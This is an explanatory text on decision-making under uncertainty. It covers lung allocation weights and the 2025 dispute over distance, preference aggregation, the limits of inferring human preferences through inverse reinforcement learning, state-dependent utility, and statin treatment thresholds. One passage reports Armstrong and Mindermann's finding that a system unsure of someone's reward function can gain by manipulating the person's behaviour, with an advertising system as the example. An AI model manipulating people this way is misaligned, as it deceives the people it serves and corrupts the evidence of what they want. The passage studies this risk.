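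Interviewers can avoid much of this confusion by asking about swings, which are specific changes in each factor, rather than whether urgency matters more than distance. For example, they can ask whether it would be better to help a patient with a month to live instead of one with a year, or to cut the journey from 1,000 miles to 100, and how much better. The answer has to change if either range changes.

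### From answers to adopted weights

Alcorn describes a plan to compare the answers with past allocations, the committee's own priorities and the requirements of federal law, and then to simulate several sets of weights, rather than simply adopt the average answer. By the time Valapour and colleagues ran the simulations, the network had settled on 15% for biology, 20% for children and 5% for past donors. They varied the other three weights and replayed the 2018 and 2019 waiting list under each combination. The table shows deaths on the waiting list over the two years, averaged over ten runs. There were 435 under the old rules.

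| Weight on placement efficiency | Urgency and survival weighted equally | Urgency weighted twice as heavily |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 260 | 231 |
| 15% | 269 | 236 |
| 20% | 280 | 247 |

The 2023 score weights urgency and survival equally, as in the scenario with 260 simulated deaths. Giving urgency twice the weight of survival would have reduced simulated deaths to 231, but with equal weights more transplants went to the people expected to live longest afterwards. The number of transplants hardly differed between scenarios, so the choice of weights was about who would get the lungs.

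The weights in an allocation score are part of a strategy, since the score is a rule for ranking patients. Few people can say in eight minutes whether placement efficiency deserves 10% or 15%, because the answer depends on how each weight would affect the waiting list. Simulation made up for this weakness in the exercise by estimating deaths and transplants, which are much closer to the outcomes people have preferences about.

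The forecasts could be wrong, however. Valapour and colleagues' simulations predicted that the transplant rate for patients with blood type O would rise from 1.54 per patient-year (one patient waiting for one year) to between 1.84 and 1.93. According to a comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* by Neeraj Sinha, who works at a member institution, the rate for type O patients fell markedly after the launch, and the network had to rescale the blood-type points that September. The broader forecast was more accurate. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early studies, found more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list, with no loss of short-term survival. But it also found that type O patients were still at a disadvantage, that lungs were travelling farther, and that more of them were being allocated outside the official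 ranking.

### The dispute over distance

Organ recovery organisations sometimes skip patients on the list, for instance to place a lung before it becomes unusable. The network calls this allocation out of sequence. In October 2025, HRSA's preliminary analysis linked a rise in the practice to the new score, and the network's board asked the lung committee for changes to reduce it. On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency from 10% to 15% as an emergency measure, according to the minutes from OPTN (2025).

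The extra five percentage points for placement efficiency came from every other criterion in proportion to its weight. Urgency and survival fell from 25% to about 23.6% each, biology from 15% to 14.2%, and the points for children from 20% to 18.9%. Going from the lowest to the highest score on placement efficiency used to add 40% as many points as doing so on urgency, and now adds 64% as many.

This can reverse the order of two patients. The ratings in the following example are invented. Both patients have the same points for biology and access, which are not included in the totals.

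| | Nearby patient | Distant patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Urgency | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Placement efficiency | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Score with the old weights | 10 + 15 + 9 = 34 | 15 + 15 + 5 = 35 |
| Score with the new weights | 9.4 + 14.2 + 13.5 = 37.1 | 14.2 + 14.2 + 7.5 = 35.8 |

The distant patient is sicker and would have received the first offer under the old weights. The new weights give it to the nearby patient, although neither patient's prognosis has changed. Their order switches when the weight on efficiency passes about 12.2%. In practice, the board also replaced the scale that converts miles into efficiency points, so real patients' ratings changed along with the weights.

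At the lung committee's meeting on 17 November, all twelve recorded votes were for no change while members monitored the trend (OPTN, 2025), so the many critics who say the committee unanimously opposed the change are right about its position at the time. The vice chair then asked which option the committee would choose if it had to. Nine members picked the 15% weight with the new distance scale, the version the committee thought least harmful, and three abstained. Four days earlier, the committee had discussed an action plan that included a short-term trial of more efficiency points, according to separate minutes (OPTN, 2025).

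HRSA's representatives argued that skipping was widespread and unfair to the patients who lost their place. About 15% of lungs had gone out of sequence in 2024. The representatives also said that compliance had fallen most in the Northeast and Midwest, where the new score had changed allocation most, and that the network now faced legal liability. In simulations, the 15% option shortened the median journey by about 100 nautical miles and reduced the number of hospitals among the first 25 places on a typical list from 16 to 14. Deaths on the waiting list rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and they rose more clearly above 15%.

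Committee members replied that skipping had already been falling for two months without any change to the score. One said that hospitals have an hour to respond at first and then half an hour for each patient, so working through the first twenty patients could take eleven hours even if the hospitals were close together. Members also worried about children and short patients, who already wait longer and are mostly women. HRSA's representative expected useful data within about two months, but a representative of the national transplant registry warned that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a significant change that soon.

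The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT, 2026) later made the same case against the change, and added that skipping had returned to its level before the 2023 score by the time the board voted. It also objected that the board had used its emergency powers before finishing the simulations the committee wanted. The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026), writing with 17 other patient groups, asked why the board had overridden its own experts. Sinha proposed that if the 15% stayed, the extra points should be taken only from the points for children, whose advantage he considered overwhelming even at 15 points. Cutting every weight in proportion is also a decision about who should give up points, even if it looks neutral.

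Much of this dispute is about prediction. Hardly anyone values a short flight for its own sake, and most supporters of extra efficiency points would have no reason to keep them if they did nothing to reduce skipping or delays. Better data could show whether the points have that effect, but people would still have to decide how many additional deaths, or how much less access for short patients, to accept in exchange for a list that organisations follow.

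The new weights took effect in May 2026, and the network accepted public comments from 20 May to 3 July (OPTN 2026). In early June a board member was still asking for public data on skipping, broken down by organ, which would help to judge the change (OPTN 2026, minutes). The emergency measure expires twelve months after taking effect unless the board makes it permanent.

### Whose answers count

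Even the average of the 2020 answers depended on a decision about how much to count each group. Counting every participant equally would have given hospital staff 44% of the influence. The participants' column in the table instead counts the six groups equally, which reduces the influence of hospital staff but also cuts the patients' share from 31% to 17%. The other four groups, with about 49 people in total, get two-thirds. The 64% weight that the general public gave to survival after transplant comes from only some of those 49 people.

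Volunteers are not a sample of the population, and Alcorn warned the committee not to treat the exercise as an opinion survey. The 2026 comments are not an opinion survey either. By the final weeks, nearly 350 people had sent a comment through the Lung Transplant Foundation's campaign, which offered a ready-made letter. This shows that many people cared about the change, but not what patients as a whole would choose.

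Averages can also hide disagreement. When patients and hospital staff compared urgency with survival after transplant, some gave extreme ratings in each direction, but the averages favored one or the other only moderately. If half a group gives urgency a 9 over survival and the other half gives survival a 9 over urgency, the geometric mean is 1, which means equal importance, even though nobody in the group rated them equally.

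Voting does not avoid the difficulty. Suppose there are three groups of equal size. The first ranks urgency above survival and survival above priority for children. The second ranks survival first, then children, then urgency, and the third ranks children first, then urgency, then survival. One majority then prefers urgency to survival, another survival to children, and a third children to urgency. These majority preferences are circular, so they violate one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions even though each group's ranking is consistent.

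In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi showed that, under two conditions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. The first is that each member's preferences over lotteries, and the group's, satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency axioms. The second is that the group prefers one lottery to another whenever all its members do, and is indifferent whenever they all are.

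Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Choosing them requires a way to compare one person's gains with another's, which the utility functions do not provide. The theorem also assumes that everyone agrees about the probabilities, but the two sides in the lung dispute expected different things from the same change. A group that disagrees in this way does better to settle on a common forecast first and then combine only its members' values, because otherwise their votes mix what they want with what they expect. The theorem does not justify averaging the percentages from the 2020 exercise either, because those were weights in a ranking rule, not utilities of outcomes.

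Some philosophers and economists reject Harsanyi's condition about mixing lotteries. Suppose two equally sick patients need the same pair of lungs, and the group is indifferent about which of them gets it. The condition then requires the group to be indifferent between giving the lungs to the first patient outright and tossing a coin. Many people think the coin toss is fairer because it gives both patients a chance. One reply is to include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome, as with the patients who want to be asked before a move.

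Adding up benefits can also leave some participants worse off than they would be on their own. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) models regions that merge their waiting lists. Merging wastes fewer organs, so in principle every region can gain. But a policy that treats all patients equally may take so many organs from regions with a large supply that those regions would do better to keep their own lists. Okada proposes a method for finding priorities that do as much good as possible while leaving essentially no region worse off than it was before. This gives every region a reason to take part, but it also protects the advantage of regions that already had more organs per patient.

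## Inferring preferences from behaviour, and why choices do not settle them

Asking people for their values is slow, and the answers often depend on the wording of the questions. A system might instead learn what people want by watching what they do, much as analysts fitted weights to past lung allocations. The usual method is inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out in 2000. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the strategy somebody already follows and looking for a reward function that would explain it. A reward function gives a score to each action in each situation.

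A machine that only copies people has little to go on in unfamiliar surroundings and no way to do better than they do. One that infers that a driver wants to arrive quickly without hitting anything can plan a route the driver has never taken.

People do not always choose what is best for them, so most versions of the method allow for random slips. The common assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, is that the probability of a choice *c* rises with its expected utility:

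P(*c*) ∝ exp(β × EU(*c*))

The number β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero they choose at random, and at very high values they almost always pick the better one. Suppose someone drinks tea on 73 mornings out of 100 and coffee on the rest. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7, so β times the difference in utility must be about 1. Tea could be better by 1 for someone with a β of 1, or better by 10 for someone with a β of 0.1. We can't tell from the choices alone whether the person has a mild preference and follows it carefully or has a strong one and follows it carelessly.

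### Errors that follow a pattern

Many human errors are systematic. Someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit makes the same mistake each time, and a method that allows only for random slips will infer that they want to smoke. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that also allows for false beliefs and temptation.

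One model of temptation divides the value of a reward by 1 + *d*, where *d* is the delay in days. Someone who discounts this way prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, because the $110 is worth only $55 today. Thirty days earlier, the same payments would have been worth about $3.23 and $3.44, so the person would have planned to wait for the larger one.

In one of Evans and colleagues' simulated examples, Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who foresees the temptation, takes a longer route to the café. In another example, someone eats at the donut shop twice and at the café once. The program gave a 59% probability that this person prefers the café, whereas a model without temptation inferred a preference for donuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to rate explanations of walks like Alice's and Beth's, they gave the highest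 ratings to giving in to temptation and avoiding it.

A probability of 59% is not much better than even, and other explanations can fit the same walk. If a noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, she may have gone that way because she wanted noodles and did not know it was closed. The program can compare these explanations only because the researchers specified which kinds of error to include.

### One behaviour, opposite aims

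Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could infer about a person's preferences without being told. They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the person's aims into behaviour and includes their skills, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the strategy, *p*(*R*), and has to infer both *R* and *p* from it.

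Consider a doctor who moves high-risk patients to monitored beds and leaves low-risk patients on the ward. All of these explanations fit everything the doctor does:

| What the doctor wants | How the doctor chooses |
| --- | --- |
| Patients to survive | Always takes the best action for that aim |
| Patients to die | Always takes the worst action for that aim |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit |
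| To do exactly what the doctor in fact does | Always takes the best action for that aim |

A machine that took over from the doctor and pursued the inferred aim would save patients under the first explanation and kill them under the second. It could do anything under the third, and it would copy the doctor under the last.

Anyone's choices also fit the opposite preferences, if the planner is reversed too. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function *R* as *p* would treat −*R*. Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*), because the two minus signs cancel. For example, the tea drinker's choices also fit a preference for coffee with a β of −1.

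Watching a person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. This makes the problem worse than other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Some of those are harmless, since multiplying every reward by ten changes no preference, and observing the person in enough different environments resolves the rest if the person always acts optimally. Without any assumption about the planner, the machine also has no safe strategy. For any strategy, there is some reward function under which the result falls short of the best possible by at least half of the largest shortfall that any strategy could have. Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved this bound in 2017 for a machine whose reward signal is corrupted in an unknown way.

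### Why simplicity does not pick the right explanation

When several theories fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

First, anyone who has a correct planner and reward function can run the planner on the reward function to get the person's strategy. A few more lines of code turn that strategy into a fixed habit with no aims, or into a wish to do whatever the person does. These empty explanations are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest explanation. Second, reversing an explanation takes only two minus signs, so it hardly changes the length. Third, the explanation that people would find reasonable is probably much longer than the empty ones, because it has to specify which actions are mistakes and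 how large those mistakes are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable account of their preferences would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

The third step is the least secure. It shows that the reasonable explanation is long, but an explanation by fixed habit must contain the person's entire behaviour, which is also long. The shortest program for that behaviour may work by first computing what the person wants and how they go wrong. If so, the habit explanation contains the reasonable one and is slightly longer. The same argument may also count against using simplicity in physics, since one could describe the universe by a single law that lists every event, yet physicists still rely on simplicity.

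This reply does not deal with the reversed explanation. A program that picks the lowest number is as short as one that picks the highest, and a list of penalties is as short as a list of rewards. Simplicity therefore gives little reason to think the doctor wants patients to live.

A tie of this kind would be harmless in physics. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, notes that if two theories always make the same predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, but either can be used for prediction. A tie between two reward functions matters because the machine is supposed to act on the reward function, not just predict the person.

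Reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, raised similar doubts (NIPS, 2018). One called the assumption about complexity strong and unjustified in the submitted version, but found the authors' response convincing. Another objected that a paper about human irrationality included no experiment with humans.

### Assumptions that would break the tie

People guess each other's aims all the time and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative because no observation of behaviour can establish them.

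Assuming that people usually do what serves their aims rules out the murderous doctor, but it also implies that the smoker wants to smoke. Developers can add a list of known biases, as Evans and colleagues did, but they will go wrong wherever the list is incomplete. Another proposal is to learn people's biases from data along with their preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object that without some limit on the kinds of error people make, nothing ensures that the system learns the right biases. They prefer to treat many errors as sensible ways of saving time and mental effort, which would provide that limit. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard in practice. They add that explaining errors as good choices for our ancestors' environment assumes that people want roughly what evolution favoured.

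An alternative is to ask people which of their own choices were mistakes. Their answers are evidence, but people tend to overlook their own biases, and their judgments can change with the order of the questions.

The process behind a choice can also be evidence of what someone prefers. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only with four tens. He has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and the cards decide who wins. She may want the money and think four tens unlikely given the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him by flattering his ego, and infer from his confidence that he has the four tens. If Alice were a computer program, her code could show whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above 50% or below it. But someone reading the code would need to know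 that a variable labelled as the chance of winning really represents that, and human brains have no such labels.

The choice of assumption matters most when the system can influence the people it observes. An advertising system might manipulate people into buying a product and then count their purchases as evidence that they like it. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a system unsure of someone's reward function can expect to gain by changing the person's behaviour to fit a reward function that is easier to satisfy.

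### Rational choices can be ambiguous too

Even if an observer could rule out error and knew that a person always maximised expected utility, the observer could not infer both the person's beliefs and their values from their choices alone.

Suppose a worker is choosing between savings plans that pay different amounts depending on whether the worker is healthy or ill at retirement. The table shows the utility of each payment to a worker who values money equally in both states. The last column divides the utilities in the ill state by three, perhaps because the worker could not travel and would have less use for the money.

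| Plan | Healthy | Ill | Expected utility if the chances are 50% and 50% | Expected utility if the chances are 25% and 75%, with utility when ill divided by three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 7.5 | 3.75 |
| C | 0 | 12 | 6 | 3 |

Each figure in the last column is half the one before it, and the same would be true of any other plan. A worker who expects to be ill but would have little use for the money therefore makes exactly the same choices as one who thinks the chances are even and values money equally in both states. In general, if *P* gives the original probabilities and *Q* any others that are above zero in every state,

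*P*(*s*) × *u*(*a*, *s*) = *Q*(*s*) × [*P*(*s*)/*Q*(*s*)] × *u*(*a*, *s*),

so a change in the probabilities can always be cancelled by a change in the utilities.

Baccelli (2019) explains in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* that the probabilities Savage's theorem derives from a person's choices are unique only if each outcome has the same utility in every state. The axioms do not guarantee this. They require people to rank prizes in the same order in every state, but dividing all the utilities in one state by three leaves that order unchanged. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* concludes that nobody can test whether Savage's probabilities are a person's real beliefs, even if the person has such beliefs and satisfies every axiom.

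Including the state in the description of the outcome does not help here, although it solved the problem of lemonade on a hot day. The worker can choose between money while healthy and money while ill only by betting on their own health, and the value of that bet depends on the probability the observer is trying to find.

In 1990 the statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the problem with a currency example, which Baccelli restates. Suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if an event happens and two dollars if it does not. Someone who is indifferent between winning a dollar if the event happens and winning a dollar if it does not seems to think the chances are even. The same person would be indifferent between winning two euros if the event happens and winning one euro if it does not. An observer who assumed that euros, instead of dollars, had a constant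 value would conclude that the person gives the event a probability of one third.

In 1987 the statistician Herman Rubin published a set of weaker axioms that do not separate utility from probability. In Rubin's system, people maximise a weighted sum of utilities across states, but the weights need not be probabilities. This is enough to make a choice, because only the product of weight and utility affects which option ranks highest.

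### Correcting beliefs without changing values

Separating beliefs from preferences matters when an adviser wants to correct the worker's beliefs. Suppose the adviser knows that the worker's chance of illness is really 50%. If the worker already believed that, plan B remains best. If the worker instead believed the chance was 75% and cares a third as much about money when ill, correcting the belief gives plan A an expected utility of 6 and plan B only 4.5. The adviser should therefore recommend different plans to these two workers, even though they have always made the same choices.

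The LessWrong essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* asks why preferences should divide into beliefs and values at all, and cites Vladimir Nesov's observation that two sets of probabilities can represent preferences just as well. The essay raises this problem for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Under the proposal, an AI would work out what an idealised humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs with true ones while treating their values with much more respect.

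For example, suppose someone thinks two possibilities are equally likely and gives them utilities of 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying each probability by its utility gives 0.25 and 0.75, which add up to one and so look like probabilities. Dividing them by the original probabilities recovers the utilities. Dividing them instead by the average of the two sets, 0.375 and 0.625, gives new utilities of about 0.67 and 1.2. The second possibility is still better, but the person's supposed beliefs are now 0.375 and 0.625 instead of equal. With more possibilities, the same averaging preserves the person's ranking of every event they might learn had happened.

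In the comments, the essay's author suggested that separating beliefs from values might have helped people share information, since someone can pass on a probability to a listener with different aims. Other commenters doubted that minds separate the two so neatly. They discussed a dog that stops barking because someone prods it with a hot poker whenever it barks. One said the dog has learned that barking leads to pain, and dislikes pain as much as before. Another thought it more likely that the connections in its brain that produce barking had weakened, which is not clearly a change in either beliefs or values.

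### Evidence that can separate them

The simplest way to get more evidence is to ask people how likely they think an event is. But paying them for accuracy can bring the problem back. Suppose the worker who expects illness with a probability of 75% is paid according to squared error, and a payment counts for a third as much to the worker when ill as when healthy. The weight on being healthy is then 0.25 × 1 and the weight on being ill is 0.75 × ⅓. These are equal, so the worker does best to report 50%. An unpaid answer avoids this distortion but gives the worker no financial reason to be careful.

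The economist Jacques Drèze showed in 1961 that situations in which people can influence what happens could provide a second kind of evidence. Suppose a worker whose savings pay out only in good health takes more care, which raises the chance of staying healthy from 50% to 80%. The adjustment in the table halves the probability of being healthy and multiplies the probability of being ill by 1.5, so it turns 50% and 50% into 25% and 75%. But it turns 80% and 20% into 40% and 30%, which do not add up to 100%, so the alternative explanation fails.

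Baccelli proves a general version, in which the observer needs as many independent sets of probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing the outcome has no downside of its own and that the value of an outcome does not depend on which option the person chose. The first assumption is unrealistic for a worker who has to give up smoking. Baccelli also shows that people need no influence over events if they depart from expected utility in certain ways. Cautious people may consider several sets of probabilities and judge each option by the least favourable one, so different options again involve different probabilities. But the sets an observer recovers from such choices may reflect people's caution as well as their beliefs.

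### Are preferences the right thing to look for?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that even perfect inference of preferences would have the wrong target. Much work on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human values, treats those values as preferences that a utility function can represent. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that people's preferences are often incomplete, and that people construct them from reasons and deeper values. The participants in the eight-minute lung exercise may well have been forming preferences as they answered.

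Incomplete preferences are different from indifference. Someone may be unable to rank a job as a lawyer against a job as a musician, and still be unable to rank them after the law firm adds a $1,000 bonus. If they had been indifferent between the two jobs, they would now prefer the law job. No single utility function can represent incomplete preferences, because it gives every outcome a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

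Defenders of complete preferences reply with an argument called a money pump. Suppose the person holds the law firm's offer with the bonus, and is willing to swap it for the musician's job and then swap that for the law job without the bonus. Each swap is acceptable to them, but they end up $1,000 worse off. The essay *There are no coherence theorems* notes that exploitation does not appear in the theorems behind expected utility, and argues that agents can avoid such losses without completing their preferences, by refusing any option worse than one they have already turned down. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that the bonus is no longer available at the second swap, so the person then has no reason to reject the job without it. This dispute is about what rationality requires, so a developer who only wants to protect a system from this kind of loss can program the refusal rule without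 resolving it.

A commenter critical of the essay found completeness reasonable and asked for a realistic case of a powerful, economically useful system without it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest tool-like systems whose preferences are consistent within a task but do not form a single utility function. Such a system could give each option a range of values, or a separate score for each criterion, and return the choice to a person when no option is clearly better. This works if someone is available to decide, but a hospital with one free bed and two patients still has to give the bed to one of them.

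*Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, another LessWrong essay, argues that utility functions are better suited to designing AI systems than to describing people. It favours models in which a person's attention moves between possible results until one action has gathered enough support, so that a deadline can change the choice. A commenter defended utility functions as approximations, saying that economists predict a good deal from very simple assumptions about utility, such as that people will buy less of something when its price rises. The essay's author agreed that the simplification is sometimes useful. But successful prediction is a weak reason to use utility functions in a system that has to serve people, because a model could predict a smoker's purchases perfectly and still be wrong about whether the smoker wants cigarettes.

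The criticism that people construct their preferences is harder to answer by changing the mathematics. A patient might refuse an operation after hearing about its risks and accept it after hearing about its benefits, and a richer utility function would not show which answer to respect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Such standards give a reason to override a passing wish, but people can disagree about them as much as about outcomes. A system also could not learn them safely by observation alone, because a nurse who breaks a rule may behave exactly like one who follows a different rule.

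## Turning a risk into an action: statin thresholds before and after a better calculator

A doctor who knows a patient's risk and what the patient cares about still has to decide whether the risk is high enough to treat. Millions of people in the United States face this decision about statins, daily tablets that lower cholesterol and the chance of a heart attack or stroke. In March 2026, US heart specialists adopted a new risk calculator that gives much lower risk estimates than the old one, and they changed the treatment thresholds at the same time. Some of the new thresholds restate the old policy in more accurate numbers, while others are based on a new judgment about how much benefit justifies taking tablets for years.

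### From burden to threshold

Let *p* be a person's risk without treatment, and let *r* be the relative risk reduction, the share of events that treatment prevents. Let *H* be the harm of an event and *B* the burden of treatment, including side effects, cost and inconvenience. As with the monitored beds, treatment is worthwhile when the reduction in risk, here *p* × *r*, multiplied by *H* is at least *B*, which gives

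*p* ≥ *B* / (*r* × *H*).

If a treatment prevents a quarter of events and its burden is 0.75% as bad as an event, the risk threshold for treating is 0.0075/0.25, or 3%. Out of 1,000 people at that risk, 30 would have an event without treatment. Treating them all prevents 7.5 events and imposes a total burden as bad as 7.5 events. Someone who minds the treatment twice as much has a threshold of 6%.

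Trials can estimate *r*, but the ratio of *B* to *H* is a value judgment. The threshold depends on both, so it can change even if no one's values do. A new drug that had the same burden but prevented half of events would lower the threshold in the example to 1.5%.

### Comparing calculators by net benefit

In 2006, the researchers Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis, which uses the threshold to score the decisions that a calculator leads to. For a threshold *t* and a group of *n* people,

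net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where TP is the number of people treated who would otherwise have had an event, and FP is the number treated who would not. The last fraction follows from the cost ratio behind the threshold. Someone with a threshold of 5% accepts up to 19 needless treatments to reach one person who would have had an event, so each needless treatment counts as 1/19.

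Suppose that of 1,000 people, 500 have a 2% risk, 300 a 4% risk and 200 a 10% risk. One calculator reports these risks correctly, and another overstates all of them by 60%. At a threshold of 5%, the accurate calculator selects only the 200 people at highest risk. Of these, 20 would have an event and 180 would not, so the net benefit per 1,000 people is 20 − 180/19, or 10.5. The inflated calculator reports 6.4% for the middle group and selects them too, which lowers the net benefit to 32 − 468/19, or 7.4.

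| Net benefit per 1,000 people | Threshold 5% | Threshold 3% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accurate calculator | 10.5 | 17.5 |
| Calculator that overstates risk by 60% | 7.4 | 12.4 |
| Treat everyone | −8.4 | 12.4 |
| Treat no one | 0 | 0 |

A decision curve plots these scores over a range of thresholds, so people with different values can each look up the scores at their own threshold. Scores are comparable only within a column, because the weight given to a needless treatment changes with the threshold.

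Both calculators rank people in the same order, so a doctor who knew about the 60% error could use the inflated calculator with a threshold of 8%, select the same 200 people and get the same 10.5.

### A calculator with lower risks

The older US calculator, the pooled cohort equations, came from studies of about 25,000 people, some born before 1930. Its replacement, PREVENT, which the American Heart Association introduced in 2023, used data from more than 3 million people. Both estimate the ten-year chance of a heart attack, a stroke or death from coronary heart disease. PREVENT leaves out race and adds kidney function, and its estimates are typically 40% to 50% lower for the same person. The two calculators rank people by risk about equally well.

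The *Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (Blumenthal, Morris and colleagues, 2026) explains why its panel adopted PREVENT. The table shows the guideline's conversion between the two calculators next to the summary of its advice from Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

| Risk category | Old calculator | PREVENT | Advice in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | below 5% | below 3% | Healthy habits; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30 to 59 |
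| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after a discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or more | 10% or more | Start a high-intensity statin |

The exception for younger people applies if their LDL cholesterol, the kind that statins lower, is between 160 and 189 mg/dL, or if their risk over thirty years is at least 10%.

*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separates the effect of the calculator from the effect of the thresholds. It applies the old and new rules to 24,199 participants in a national health survey, who represent about 180 million adults aged 30 to 79. The totals include people who already take a statin.

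| Rule | Adults taking or recommended a statin |
| --- | --- |
| Old calculator, 7.5% threshold | 77.5 million |
| PREVENT, 7.5% threshold | 67.1 million |
| PREVENT, 5% threshold | 74.5 million |
| Old calculator, optional threshold of 5% | 86.2 million |
| PREVENT, optional threshold of 3% and the criteria for younger people | 107.0 million |

Changing only the calculator would have removed 10.4 million people from the group firmly recommended a statin. Lowering the threshold to 5% restored 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. The optional criteria, under which a statin is reasonable but not firmly recommended, cover 20.8 million more people than the 2018 optional criteria did.

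No single threshold could have reproduced the old decisions exactly, because the two calculators rank patients differently as well as giving them different risks. Under the firm recommendation, the share of men taking or recommended a statin fell by 4.0 percentage points, while the share of women rose by 0.6. The share fell more among Black adults (4.3 points) than among white adults (1.5), probably because the old calculator's race term gave Black adults higher risks. Diao and colleagues warn that this could widen a gap in treatment, since Black Americans already die of heart disease at higher rates and are less likely to receive recommended statins.

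The guideline also extends risk-based recommendations to people aged 76 to 79, adding 2.1 million people. Diao and colleagues cite a review of 28 trials that found statins had a weaker effect in people over 75. Under the formula, a smaller relative reduction raises the threshold, but the guideline uses 5% for this group too.

Other estimates of the expansion vary, largely because researchers counted different people. The American College of Cardiology's *NHANES Analyses Shed Light on Expanded Statin Eligibility, Treatment Gaps* (2026) reports that Timothy Anderson and colleagues found 21.5 million newly eligible adults among those without cardiovascular disease. *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines* (Spitz, Metlock and colleagues, 2026) reported only 11.2 million, but its sample represented 78 million adults instead of 180 million. The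 share eligible in that sample rose 14.5 points, from 39.8% to 54.3%, compared with the 11.6 points that Diao and colleagues found.

### An old judgment in new numbers

Spitz and colleagues cite evidence that the old calculator overstated risk by 40% to 80%. If so, someone with an estimate of 7.5% had a true risk between 7.5/1.8 and 7.5/1.4, or about 4.2% to 5.4%. The new 5% threshold falls within that range, so it roughly preserves the 2018 policy. Keeping the threshold at 7.5% would have changed the policy, even though the number stayed the same, because doctors would have begun to require a noticeably higher true risk before recommending a statin.

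This reasoning assumes that the earlier panels meant to treat the people whose risk the old calculator put at 7.5% or more. If they meant to treat people whose true risk was at least 7.5%, then the old calculator led doctors to overprescribe, and the threshold should have stayed at 7.5%. The history favours the first reading, at least for the lower threshold at which doctors should begin to consider a statin. Blumenthal and colleagues report that the 2013 panel already had trial evidence of a net benefit at event rates as low as 3%, but set that lower threshold at 5% because the calculator might be overstating risk.

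Summaries differ on which old threshold the new 3% replaces. epocrates' *New ACC/AHA dyslipidemia guideline shifts prevention earlier, endorses PREVENT risk model* (2026) equates it with 7.5%, but the guideline's own conversion pairs it with 5%. For 3% to match 7.5%, the old calculator would have had to overstate risk by 150%. The conversion to 5% fits the evidence much better, since correcting 5% for an overstatement of 40% gives 3.6%, and correcting it for 80% gives 2.8%. The panel also found that, among adults whose eligibility depends on their risk, the old 5% would select 26 million and the new 3% would select 25 million.

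The advice for these people has nevertheless become firmer. The 2018 guideline said that additional risk factors "may justify" a statin at borderline risk. The 2026 guideline calls it reasonable to start one after a discussion. A 3% threshold selects about as many people as before, but that doesn't establish that those people should take a statin.

### What the 3% rests on

The panel's independent argument compares the number of heart attacks and strokes that statins prevent with the number of cases of diabetes, their most common serious side effect, that they cause. In *Dyslipidemia 2026*, Guideline Central's digital edition of the guideline, the assumptions are that a moderate-intensity statin prevents 35% of heart attacks and strokes and causes one extra case of diabetes for every 100 people treated for ten years. If *p* is the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke without a statin,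 the two numbers are equal when 0.35 × *p* = 0.01, which gives a risk of 2.9%, or about 3%.

This is the threshold formula with one case of diabetes counted as being as bad as one heart attack or stroke, and no other burden counted. Blumenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the two are not equally severe. If diabetes is half as bad, the threshold falls to 1.4%. If diabetes is equally bad and ten years of daily tablets are 0.5% as bad as a heart attack or stroke, the threshold rises to 4.3%.

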